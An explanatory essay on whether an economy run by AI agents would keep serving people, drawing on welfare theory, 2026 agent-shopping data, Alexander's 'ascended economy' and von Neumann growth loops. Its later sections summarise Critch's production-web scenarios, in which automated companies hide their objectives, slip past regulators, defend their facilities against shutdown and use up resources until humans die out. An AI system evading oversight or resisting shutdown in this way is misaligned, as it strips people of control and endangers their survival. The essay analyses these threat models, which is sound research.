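# Can an economy run by AI agents be kept serving people?

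## How profit-seeking markets serve people, and what AI agents change

In an AI-run economy, AI agents make most decisions on production, trade and investment. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks, such as buying, selling or hiring, with little human direction. No country has such an economy, but technology companies now offer agents that shop and pay on a user's behalf. Economists and AI researchers have begun to study whether an AI-run economy would still serve people.

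*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey written for economists, borrows an example of an instruction an AI agent might receive: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't require the agent to sell anything that makes people better off. Many human managers receive instructions with the same omission, yet economies full of profit-seeking companies have fed and clothed people rather well. Any worry about AI agents has to start from why those economies have managed this.

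Profit is what a business earns from sales minus its costs. The labour share is the part of national income paid for human work; the rest goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and software. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price, such as factory soot on a neighbour's washing. A financialised economy is one in which financial markets and returns on assets guide most decisions about what to produce. Such an economy can be staffed entirely by people, and an AI-run economy could in principle base production on shoppers' orders with almost no stock market, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

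### Why profit can serve people

A company makes a profit only if buyers pay more for its product than its materials and labour cost. These inputs have a price because other companies could use them to make something else that buyers want. Profit is therefore a fallible sign that the company has moved resources to a use that buyers value more. Competitors notice the profit and enter the trade, the price falls towards cost, and buyers end up with most of the gain, even if nobody involved cares about them.

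Economists have an exact version of the idea, called the first welfare theorem. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put it into its modern form in the 1950s. Under certain conditions, when prices in competitive markets match supply with demand, the result is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other feasible arrangement would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

To prove this, suppose markets have settled, and someone proposes a different arrangement that makes Ann better off and nobody worse off. At current prices, Ann's new basket of goods must cost more than she has to spend, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least what they have to spend, since anyone who could get something just as good for less would have done so and spent the difference on a little more. Together, the new baskets therefore cost more than everyone's combined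 income. But combined income equals the value of everything the economy owns and makes, and profit-seeking companies have already chosen the most valuable production plan at those prices. The new baskets are worth more than anything the economy can supply, so the proposed arrangement is impossible.

The argument depends on four conditions. Buyers and sellers must take prices as given, which rules out market power. There must be no externalities, meaning that consumption and production affect nobody outside the deal. People must have good information about what they are buying. And markets must be complete, with a price for everything people care about, including goods delivered next year or only if their house burns down.

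A hypothetical example shows what the theorem leaves out. Two people want the only dose of a medicine. One is a patient who needs it badly and can pay $20. The other has a trivial use for it, such as treating an ornamental fish, and will pay $200. A profit-seeking seller sells to the fish owner. This is Pareto efficient because giving the dose to the patient instead would make the fish owner worse off. He values it at $200, and she can offer him only $20 for it.

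Now suppose the patient already owned the dose. The fish owner offers her $200, and she refuses because she needs the medicine. That outcome is also Pareto efficient. The theorem applies to both outcomes, which differ because of who owned what at the start. If the seller owns the dose but somebody gives the patient another $200 before the sale, she outbids the fish owner and the same profit-seeking seller sells it to her. Markets respond to what people want and can pay for, which may differ from what they need, so how well markets serve people depends on how money is distributed among them.

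The example also understates what markets can do, because it fixes the supply at one dose. If further doses cost $15 each to make, competing manufacturers will make a second one and sell it to the patient for less than $20. This response of supply to price is most of the case for profit, but it depends on the four conditions. A manufacturer who has no rivals and must charge everyone the same price earns $185 from one dose sold at $200 and only $10 from two doses sold at $20, so he makes one and the patient goes without. If the medicine is an antibiotic, treating the fish helps to breed resistant bacteria, and the price does not reflect the harm to other people. If the patient cannot tell medicine from chalk, people selling chalk can charge less than those selling the real medicine. And if the cure would let her earn $2,000 next month, she could easily repay a $200 loan, but in most places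 nobody will lend her the money on that prospect.

Each of the four conditions fails in some real markets. Economists use the theorem as a benchmark to find what has gone wrong in a market, and it is useful in the same way for AI agents.

### Three meanings of "serving people"

People who argue about whether an economy serves people often mean different things. One meaning is that the economy meets demand that people can pay for. Another is that it raises welfare, so that people live longer, healthier or more satisfying lives. The third is that people control the economy, in the sense that they can change its course when they dislike where it is going.

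An industry can do well on one of these and badly on another, as tobacco does. It meets a demand that people pay for, cheaply and reliably, but it kills a large share of its regular customers, so it does badly on welfare. People still kept control over it. Governments taxed cigarettes, banned advertisements for them and banned smoking in offices and bars, and smoking fell in many countries.

The opposite combination is harder to find in history but easy to imagine. AI-run companies could supply every household in a town with a comfortable income and excellent medical care, while the residents had no way to replace the managers or change what the companies build. Paid demand would be met and welfare would be high, but the residents would have lost the ability to correct problems. They might not miss that ability until their medical care got worse.

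The first welfare theorem is about demand backed by money. It supports conclusions about people's welfare only if we also assume that people choose what is good for them, and it has no bearing on who controls the economy.

### What has kept economies in line so far

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses on control and asks what has tied economies to human interests until now. It identifies two kinds of tie. Explicit ties are things people do deliberately to steer the economy, such as boycotting a company, going on strike, buying products that match their values, preferring to work in some industries over others, and giving to causes. (Voting and regulation also steer the economy, but from outside it.) The implicit tie is the economy's dependence on people. Companies need workers and customers, so most of what happens in an economy follows from millions of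 ordinary decisions that people make without the economy in mind.

Coffee is an example of how profit-seeking markets can serve people. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, acting mostly in their own interest, maintain a system that reliably supplies coffee to consumers in rich countries. Those consumers have money for coffee mainly because they too do work that someone will pay for.

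Kulveit and colleagues cite two American figures to show how human the present economy is. Consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70% of gross domestic product, and labour's share of income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. The two shares overlap and can't be added together, because one measures spending and the other income. Both also make the argument look slightly stronger than it is. Consumer spending includes a good deal of medical care paid for by insurers and public programmes, which households do not choose the way they choose coffee. Economists also dispute whether the labour share is stable, because several measures of it fall after about 2000. Still, the broad picture of people producing for other people seems right.

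If AI agents can do the work, a strike costs the employer little, and employers can staff an industry even when people refuse to work in it on moral grounds. Consumers who have lost their wages also have less spending to withhold in a boycott. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit tie, the economy's need for people, matters more, and that people easily overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy without it. They argue that because even the cruellest regimes of the past needed their people, those people kept some influence, and systems that could not meet basic needs eventually fell.

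Being economically necessary may give people only limited protection. The cotton plantations of the American South depended on enslaved workers and treated them atrociously for generations. Being needed helps workers when they can also refuse to work. Retired people, by contrast, do no paid work but live decently in many countries because they have pensions and votes. So income and political rights can substitute for usefulness, at least for part of the population and as long as everyone else respects those rights. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well on capital income or public transfers, but they doubt that such arrangements would last, since a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. The disagreement is therefore less about markets than about whether people's rights would still be respected once the economy no longer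 needed them.

### Agents that choose on people's behalf

AI agents may make many of people's choices for them long before they do most of the work. Hadfield and Koh examine what happens to the welfare theorems when an agent shops for a person. Nobody can specify in advance what they would want in every situation, just as no contract covers every contingency, so the agent's choices will differ somewhat from the ones its user would have made.

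When an agent's choices differ from what its user wants, the user gets a worse basket of goods, just as if he had made the mistake himself. Such mistakes can also move prices, so that prices no longer reflect what people want and producers respond to the wrong signals. According to Hadfield and Koh, this distortion of prices doesn't happen if each consumer is too small to affect the price and the agents' mistakes are independent of each other and average out to zero.

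Averaging many agents' judgments reduces error much more when their mistakes are independent. Suppose 10,000 agents each misjudge by about $10 what a pair of shoes is worth to their users, some too high and others too low. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the average is $10 divided by the square root of 10,000, or ten cents. Many users get the wrong shoes, but the price still closely reflects what the shoes are worth to users on average. If all 10,000 agents run on the same model and that model overvalues one brand by $10, the average is off by $10 however many shoppers join.

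Reuters reporters may have found a shared error of this kind when they sent Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, to buy presents for five fictional relatives (*Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?*, 2026). Asked for athletic shoes, Muse set a $60 limit to stay within the overall budget and then suggested only Skechers, although Nike and Adidas both sell plenty of shoes for less than that. A single test cannot establish whether Muse treats other shoppers the same way. If it does, the error could affect many of them. Muse placed 53% of all agent orders on the network of the fraud-prevention company Forter in the week to 29 November, according to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), while xAI's Grok placed 19% and OpenAI's ChatGPT 18%. Forter sees only its own merchants, but with three products placing 90% of agent orders there, errors are unlikely to be independent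 across shoppers.

Companies that make agents may also have their own reasons to influence what the agents choose. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Muse is free to use but expensive to run, and that Meta hopes to cover the cost with transaction fees on purchases made through its agents. These fees could give Meta an incentive to favor some shops over ones its users would prefer, though Landymore does not report that Meta does this.

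Shoppers could still benefit. An agent that checks every shop's price in seconds makes it harder for sellers to overcharge by removing much of the work of comparing prices. Hadfield and Koh also cite two theoretical results in which distorted choices help the consumer. In a model by Ichihashi and Smolin, an AI adviser deliberately biases its recommendations to push down a monopolist's price. Dai and Koh find that the gap between what people want and what their agents choose can lower market prices enough to leave consumers better off, even after accounting for the agents' mistakes. These are possibilities in models, and which of them a real agent resembles depends on who designs it and who pays for it.

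### When preferences stop being an anchor

So far we have assumed that people's wants stay fixed while companies and agents try to satisfy them. The welfare theorem also depends on this assumption, since it takes preferences as given and measures the outcome against them.

A company whose customers don't want its product can improve the product or try to change what they want. Suppose a real improvement costs $30 per customer. The company will improve the product if changing a customer's mind costs $80, but will change the customer's mind if that costs only $8. Companies have profited by giving people what they want partly because those wants were expensive to change. AI systems that understood people much better than people understand themselves could make them cheap to change.

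Parents can change what a five-year-old wants, sometimes by pressure but more often by pointing out a consequence or deciding what the child sees, and the child's picture of the world comes largely from them. If very capable AI systems had similar influence over adults, an economy could satisfy everyone's preferences every day and still be heading somewhere people would not have chosen at the outset. Preferences would then be a poor constraint on the economy, because the AI systems running it could change them. Cigarettes are a small-scale precedent, since nicotine creates much of the demand that the industry then meets.

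Such persuasion has limits. Advertisers have tried to influence people for well over a century with patchy results, and persuasion cannot stop people feeling hunger, pain or cold. Rival systems may also push a person toward different things, and his own agent could warn him about the others. Broadly liberal societies already restrict gambling, drugs and advertising to children, and could extend that sort of protection. But a general protection of adults against persuasion is hard to reconcile with the premise that adults are the best judges of what they want, which economists need in order to infer welfare from people's choices.

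There is little direct evidence from commerce. In a survey for *Black Friday 2026*, a report by the trade publication PYMNTS, 48% of the shoppers who used AI said it had decided or strongly influenced which store they bought from. They reported less influence on what they bought. Changing where people shop is very different from changing what they want, but a survey would also miss any influence that people didn't notice.

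### What agents buy at the end of 2026

AI agents still make only a very small share of purchases. Headlines often suggest a larger share because they use broader measures. The software company Salesforce predicted that AI would influence $75.8 billion of $357 billion in global online sales during the week ending on Cyber Monday, 30 November, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. That is about a fifth, but a sale can count as influenced even when a person did the buying. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites grew 91% over the year, but this figure counts consumers clicking on links.

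Analysts disagree about whether those visitors are more likely to buy. Adobe found that their visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits. But etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reports that, according to the analytics company Quantum Metric, 3.01% of visits that came through AI in the five days before Cyber Monday ended in a purchase, compared with 3.82% of all retail visits.

The figures are smaller for orders that agents place themselves. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) projects just under $50 billion of "AI-driven" commerce in the United States this year, roughly 3% of online sales. According to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), the same firm forecasts $1.44 billion for sales that agents complete from start to finish, which works out at about 0.1% of online sales. The consultancy Bain puts agents at 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value,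 as iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) reports. From Black Friday to Cyber Monday, the payments company Stripe recorded about $20 million in agent orders through its wallet, Link. Landymore, citing the *New York Times*, compares this with the $40 billion in payments that Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. Link carries only some of Stripe's agent orders, so the comparison slightly understates them.

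Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders over the long weekend as in the previous peak season, though it gives no absolute number and the base was clearly tiny. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Travel accounted for more than 40% of agent spending through Link in one week of November, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Uber's figures, cited in the same report, give a better sense of scale. About 500 of roughly 320 million trips and orders in the last week of October came through agents.

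The agents also make many mistakes. Visa sent 22 of them on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. The other trips often failed because the agent misread the shopper's preferences or did not know what to ask. These failures show that the gap between wants and choices that Hadfield and Koh describe is currently wide.

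For now, most people keep control of their purchases. Only 23% of American adults trust AI to handle payments for them, according to Wahba, and in the Reuters test Muse asked for approval before completing a purchase. About 8% of shoppers have let an agent buy something, a Salesforce researcher says in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. The share may be much higher in China. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* cites a different company's survey that puts it at 39% there.

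Retailers are setting limits too. Amazon has blocked Muse from its shop, though it is reportedly reconsidering, and United Airlines does not let outside agents book flights. Walmart plans to admit Muse within limits it sets. Digiday reports that Target, ahead of a partnership with Google's Gemini, has changed its terms so that anything an agent buys counts as authorised by the shopper, who is responsible for the agent's mistakes.

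## The ascended economy, in which production serves no human purpose

In May 2016 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used the term "ascended economy" for an economy that gradually slips out of human control until it has no relation to human purposes. His fullest account is *Ascended Economy?*, a post on his blog at the time, Slate Star Codex. It follows a company that makes batteries for electric cars.

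### The battery company

At the start, the battery company serves the purposes of the people involved with it. The inventor hopes that technology will improve the human race. The workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the supply chain, a mother buys an electric car and drives her child to soccer.

Alexander then replaces them one by one. A program that breeds and tests battery designs replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a superintelligent business program replaces the chief executive. An investment fund run by an algorithm becomes the owner. Finally he removes the mother, and the company instead makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials from one industrial site to another. If this happens everywhere, automated banks lend to automated companies, which supply other automated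 companies. These companies could dig mines, lay railways and eventually colonise other planets. Alexander calls the result "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

The story combines three independent claims: that each replacement is profitable, that each one removes a human purpose from the economy, and that the economy left at the end can keep itself going.

It is easiest to believe that companies would profit from replacing their staff, since they have long replaced workers with machines when the machines were cheaper. Alexander had less evidence in 2016 that replacing managers and investors would also be profitable. He pointed to the DAO, a leaderless investment fund that allocated money by its members' votes, and to a group that advertised on his blog and was trying to invest using machine learning. He reasoned that hedge fund managers keep a share of the returns, so a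 program that invested equally well and kept nothing would have an advantage over them.

A company cannot dismiss its customers, though. Suppose the mother will pay $5,000 for a battery and a trucking company will pay $6,000. If a battery costs $4,000 to make, the factory earns money by supplying both. The mother goes without only if she can no longer pay, perhaps because a robot has her job, or if a battery material is so scarce that the factory can make only one. So the company's pursuit of profit would not be enough by itself to replace human customers.

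The human purposes in the story also matter in different ways. A battery runs just as well if its designer never cared about humanity. Automating the staff may even make batteries cheaper, so that more people can afford them. Automation also removes people who could strike or refuse an order, which leaves the public with less control. But production loses its human beneficiaries only when the mother is gone and no owner is left to spend the profits on himself.

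Alexander thought this change was already under way. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), he observed that most consumers are companies, governments and other organisations. But a carmaker that buys steel is buying it for the people who will drive the cars. Statisticians leave that steel out of gross domestic product to avoid counting it twice, so consumer spending can still make up most of the American total.

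### Whether production can go on without consumers

Alexander's example of an economy with no consumers has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells to the other, and together they could fill the universe with steel and robots even if nobody wanted either. He said he did not know whether anything as complicated as a real economy could form such a loop.

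An example with invented numbers shows what the loop requires. Suppose a robot takes 2 tonnes of steel to make, producing a tonne of steel uses up 0.2 robots, and each job takes one period. One robot then yields 5 tonnes of steel, which yield 2.5 robots. The stock therefore grows by a factor of 2.5 every two periods, or about 1.58 per period. Two companies that sell only to each other and start with 100 robots and 316 tonnes of steel have 158 robots and 500 tonnes after one period, and 250 robots and 791 tonnes after two.

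The mathematician John von Neumann had a general theory of such loops by 1932, when he presented it at Princeton. As von Neumann (1945) explains in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, the English version of his paper, he wanted to study goods that people make from each other, in circles if necessary. Each production process has a fixed recipe of inputs and outputs. The expansion factor, α, is the largest number for which some combination of processes satisfies, for every good:

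α × amount the processes use up ≤ amount they produce

If the two companies make s tonnes of steel and r robots in a period, the conditions are:

α × 2r ≤ s (for steel)

α × 0.2s ≤ r (for robots)

Multiplying the two together gives 0.4α² ≤ 1, so α cannot exceed 1/√0.4, or about 1.58.

Von Neumann also proved that α equals the interest factor at which every process in use exactly breaks even. In this loop, that happens when a robot costs as much as 3.16 tonnes of steel. The robot maker turns 2 tonnes of steel into a robot worth 3.16 tonnes. The steel maker uses up 0.2 robots, worth 0.63 tonnes, to make 1 tonne. Both earn a 58% return per period, which they can pay to their lenders, so an auditor would find two profitable companies with reliable customers.

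In von Neumann's growth model, robots and steel mills can replace the demand that people provide, because the model does not distinguish between producers and consumers (Peskin 2019, *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*). A company that needs steel is a customer for steel. The economist Anton Korinek, in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), also calls it a fallacy that an economy needs humans to provide demand. His model treats humans and machines alike, as entities that supply labour and absorb output to maintain themselves or multiply. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) applies the same mathematics to biology. Bacteria have been turning nutrients into more bacteria for billions of years without any outside demand for them.

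Telser (2018), in *A New Essay on Von Neumann's Growth Model*, disagrees, arguing that there can be no growth in the model if active firms produce for each other and balance their budgets. The steel and robot loop looks like a counterexample, at least if balancing a budget means spending exactly what comes in, as in Peskin's rule. The robot maker can trade all 158 of its new robots for the steel maker's 500 tonnes of steel. Both budgets then balance, and both companies produce more in the next period.

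### What the loop leaves for people

The loop can run without people, but it can also support them. Each period, the two companies produce 1.58 times what they use up, so people could take about 37% of both goods (1 − 1/1.58) without shrinking the loop. In the first period, that would be 58 of the 158 robots and 184 of the 500 tonnes of steel, leaving the companies with what they started with. The loop would still grow by 26% per period if people took 20%, but it would shrink by 21% per period if they took half.

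That 37% is the companies' entire profit. In 1960 the economist Michio Morishima extended von Neumann's model so that owners spend part of their profits on consumption, as the HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* explains. If the owners of the two companies are people, and they spend half of the profit on themselves, the loop grows by 29% per period and serves them well. The same mines and factories could instead give people nothing and grow by 58%. Technology determines whether the loop can sustain itself, but not whether it serves anyone, which depends on who has a claim to the surplus. The companies that give people least also grow fastest, which favours them in competition. Competition of this kind is central to Andrew Critch's production web, a scenario of automated companies that trade mainly with each other.

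People do appear in von Neumann's original version, but only as workers. He counts their necessities as an input to production, like coal, and assumes that all other income goes into further production. Suppose that feeding the miners used up another 0.1 robots per tonne of steel, because farms also need machines. The expansion factor would then be 1.29. Replacing the miners with machines that needed no food would raise it to 1.58, so in this example the economy grows faster without people.

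Output figures might not show that production had stopped serving people. According to *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model*, under fairly general conditions the growth path that is best for consumers in the long run coincides, after an initial period, with the path of fastest expansion. An economy investing heavily for people's benefit could therefore look, for a long time, much like one with no people in it.

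### Chips, ore and farmland

The two-company loop leaves out most of what makes real production difficult. If each robot also needs a chip and neither company makes chips, production stops when the chips run out, however much steel is left, and α is zero. An economy that can make 99% of its necessary inputs still has to get the rest from outside, and as long as people own the outside suppliers, it has to offer those people something they want. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* gives the general intuition that the growth rate should fall as an economy has to produce more kinds of goods and rise as it gains more technologies for producing them.

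Real factories give some idea of the possible speed. The economist Robin Hanson, in a passage Alexander quotes in his book review, estimates that today's machine shops and factories take roughly one to three months to make machines with about the same total mass as their own. They rely on human workers and on metal and electricity from elsewhere, so the estimate covers only part of a complete loop. Building the mines, chip plants and power stations would take longer.

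Von Neumann also assumed that natural resources could expand without limit, but real ore gets harder to dig. If a tonne of steel came to use up 0.45 robots, α would fall to 1.05, and people could take only about 5% of output before the loop began to shrink. Even if people took nothing, the loop would stop growing at 0.5 robots per tonne and shrink by about 9% per period at 0.6. Von Neumann noted that α might be below 1, which would mean the processes are unproductive.

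Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, finds that a machine-only economy is feasible and that machines with low productivity compete with humans for resources. More productive machines can support a larger human population. The danger to people in his model comes from the scarcity of things that nobody can produce more of, such as land or energy. For example, a field that grows wheat can also hold solar panels. If the robot companies offer the landowner $3,000 a year for it and a farmer can offer only $600, the robot companies get the field, for the same reason that the fish owner in the earlier example got the medicine.

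Rushkoff (2025), in *When AIs become consumers*, gives a more recent and more cheerful version of the story, in which AI agents earn cryptocurrency by working for companies and spend it on energy, memory, network access and computing power. He attributes this vision to technology billionaires and hopes it would free everyone else. Investors would lose interest in food and housing, and people could manage these as shared resources. But he also expects competition for energy to continue, and farms and houses need energy too. People running a separate economy would still have to outbid the machines for energy, or hold rights to it that the machines' owners could not buy.

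### How people might drop out

Even if a closed loop could sustain itself, it is hard to see how one would start, an objection Alexander raised himself. The first companies sell to people because there is nobody else to sell to. Later companies sell to those companies, and so on, so every company exists to meet human demand, directly or indirectly. A very rich person could pay for a loop of steel and robots, but would have little reason to.

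Alexander answers that a loop might form by accident, and he cites a case in which two pricing programs pushed a book about flies above $20 million. The biologist Michael Eisen tells the story in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A researcher in his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic, and found used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to undercut it slightly. The other then set its own price at 1.270589 times the first seller's new price. Eisen suspects that the second seller had no copy and needed the margin to buy one if an order came in.

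The two multipliers together raise the price by a factor of 1.268 a day. At that rate, a price of $135 reaches the peak of $23,698,655.93 in about seven weeks. Someone evidently noticed the day after the peak, when the first seller's price fell to $106.23. The other seller's price soon followed, falling to $134.97.

So two programs can fall into a loop that neither seller intended. But this loop consisted only of prices, and as far as Eisen could tell nobody bought the book, so it could run for weeks without using materials or costing money. A loop of steel and robots needs real materials every period, so it could form by accident only if every one of them happened to be supplied. An ascended economy also lacks people like the book's sellers, who could correct a silly price once they saw it.

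Alexander's other route is slower. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the final customer, and each wants something slightly different from what the one below it wants, the mine may end up doing something very strange. He mentions plans for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, where traders could exploit tiny delays in market prices, and wonders whose needs they would meet.

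Such deviations add up much more when they go in the same direction. If each of 100 layers orders 1% more than its customers need, the last one makes about 2.7 times the amount originally needed. If the 1% errors are independent and as likely to be too low as too high, the typical total error is only about 10%. Companies also have some protection against drift, because a supplier that makes the wrong thing loses its buyers. The danger is greatest when all the layers share a bias and no buyer along the way has a reason to object.

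### Shareholders of last resort

Alexander also argued against his own scenario on the grounds that companies need owners as well as customers. People have to finance the first company, and if it invests in a second, which invests in a third, people still indirectly own the whole chain. He concluded that humans should always be the "stockholders of last resort", though he asked whether this was right. A reader named Graeme commented that even if nearly everyone became economically obsolete, the few million people who had owned the first successful AI systems would be extremely rich consumers.

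However, human ownership could erode. Alexander imagined a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity with a fixed preference for mathematical research. He expected such non-human owners to matter only in proportion to their wealth. If the charity held 0.1% of the economy's money, the other 99.9% would still be spent according to human preferences.

That small proportion could grow. Suppose an automated fund owned 0.1% of the loop that earns 58% per period and reinvested all its profits, while people owned the rest and consumed all of theirs. The people's holdings would stay the same size, and the fund would own more than half of the loop after 16 periods. If people consumed only half of their profits, this would take about 34 periods. Korinek lists greater patience as one way machines could accumulate resources under ordinary property rights. The example assumes that the law lets a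 fund without human beneficiaries own property indefinitely, and that no government taxes it.

Even with human owners, the economy might grow far beyond anything its owners could want. Alexander imagined it serving the same few billion people with luxuries such as glacier water from Pluto. He hoped that governments or charities would give every citizen some shares, which he thought would be a really good outcome, at least for a while. In the longer term, he worried that companies built only to make money would try to get around any rule against harming people.

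### The origins of the idea, and Alexander's doubts

Alexander took the idea partly from the philosopher Nick Land, but he was unsure he had understood Land, so he called his essay only "inspired by" him. On Alexander's reading, Land thinks the economy itself acquires a kind of agency and doesn't consider the outcome a disaster.

The other influence was Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which Alexander was reviewing. Hanson expects people to scan human brains and run them as software. Companies would copy the best workers as often as they liked, and wages would fall to the cost of running the software. Alexander thought competition would then strip these workers of leisure, love and any thought unrelated to the job, until their economy was hardly different from one staffed by robots.

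Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that many human traits are useful at work. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and people who cultivate relationships often do better than those who only finish the task in front of them. He expected competition to adapt such traits before discarding them. His argument is reasonable for software copied from human brains, but it is less reassuring about the battery company, whose robots never had these traits.

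Alexander did not expect an ascended economy. He thought superintelligent AI would probably emerge in a laboratory and transform the world before anyone had time to build an economy around it. The scenario was his guess at what would happen if Hanson were right that AI is hard to build, that no sudden explosion of intelligence is near and that growth will be fast, but wrong that copied human minds will do much of the work. In that case, Alexander wrote, the first couple of years probably wouldn't be so bad. People would at least see the danger coming, because many companies' systems would approach superintelligence at around the same time, though he doubted people would be in a good position to deal with it.

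## Competitive pressure and the production web

Alexander's battery company loses its human purposes one replacement at a time, and at each step somebody could decide to stop. The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks competition would prevent that. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with each other and need nothing from outside. Humans go extinct in his story, although nobody sets out to kill them.

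### One ending, several routes

Version 1a starts with technology companies selling a management assistant, which studies a business's cash flows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest, so those in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to deal mostly with each other and with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One company then develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years most of the web's human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

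For a while people do very well, because goods are plentiful and cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to purely digital currencies and leave regulators without a useful paper trail. Each company aims, loosely, to maximise production in its industry, but its real objective is encoded in a large network of parameters that nobody can read. Even board members can't tell "whether these companies are serving or merely appeasing humanity". Antitrust lawyers have no case because they have to show harm to consumers, who are getting bargains.

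By the time people agree that the companies threaten their survival, the facilities are well defended and supply too many basic needs to be shut down. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Version 1b reverses the order of automation. A coding assistant replaces engineers first, and a company in the web later builds the software that replaces managers. In version 1c, the banks automate themselves and keep the companies as customers, while governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries follow or fall behind. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends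 on them. Both versions end as 1a does. In a faster version, 1d, factories are spreading across the Earth little more than a year after the first trading software appears, and people receive free houses and occasionally free yachts during that time.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a newer version in which some countries give robots legal rights. The robots join the workforce as legal persons and become the main producers and consumers, and eventually most of the voters. Stock market indices come to depend on industries in which robots serve robots. In a growing number of regions, solar panels earn more than crops, so farmland disappears and most of the remaining people starve. Giving the robots incomes and votes fills a gap in the 2021 versions, which don't explain how shareholders lose the benefit of companies they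 own.

### Why fixing one company might not help

Critch calls the competitive pressure in these stories a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and she catches up, so the process is robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because different people can lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to stay away.

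According to Critch, competition is robust because it acts as a control loop. A company that produces more slowly loses business to whichever rivals are faster. If a battery company keeps human managers as a safeguard and this makes its batteries 5% more expensive, its customers move to an automated rival, and the industry ends up about as automated as before. A programmer who made one company's AI system safer but slower would run into the same problem.

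Critch still wants people to improve individual systems, but he thinks society probably also needs to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He doesn't say what level would be tolerable. He thinks some robust processes are good, and he endorses a proposal for market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

The matching endings are weak evidence that the process is robust, since Critch wrote all of them. Countries have sometimes overcome real competitive pressures. Child labour was cheap, and a mill owner who gave it up alone risked losing business to those who didn't, but many countries ended it in their factories with laws that bound all the mills. That history supports Critch's view that changing the rules for the whole group can work better than correcting one member.

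### The premises and their weak points

Critch's argument depends on four premises: automated companies outcompete the rest, they come to trade mostly with each other, oversight falls behind, and resources shift away from human use.

Automation gives a company an advantage only if buyers want what it sells at least as much as the human alternative. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Alex Imas described an experiment in which participants could pay real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if an AI system had. When they heard that there were 500 copies, the value they placed on the human-made print fell sharply, while the value they placed on the AI-made print stayed the same. Imas thinks people may also pay extra for a doctor to deliver a diagnosis in person, even if software does the rest of the job.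 But few buyers will pay extra for steel made by people, and nobody has data on how many jobs people would pay extra to have a human do.

Competition can also push companies to automate more than is best for them jointly. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), this happens even though every company can see that automation reduces workers' incomes and therefore their spending. Suppose each of ten companies can save $20,000 a year by automating one job, and each lost job cuts customers' spending enough to reduce the ten companies' combined profits by $30,000, or $3,000 each. A company that automates alone gains $17,000. If all ten automate, each saves $20,000 but loses $30,000. A company that bore the whole $30,000 loss from automating a job would keep the worker. The companies in this model depend on human customers, so it fits the early part of Critch's story, before the production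 web stops needing them.

The premise that automated companies will trade mostly with each other is far from true today. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, said in the same interview that, counting the whole supply chain, capital's share in American computers and electronics has stayed at about 50%. Most of the rest goes to workers along the chain. Trammell does expect some supply chains to become fully automated. Patel suggested that money would then flow from people to the machine economy and little would come back, since machines have no preference for coffee made by a human barista.

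But a production web keeps growing only if its owners always want more, or if its companies reinvest whether or not any person wants the output. In an example from Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the owners together want only 200 units of fish and coconuts, while their machines could make 10,000, so machines stand idle and the owners have no reason to build more.

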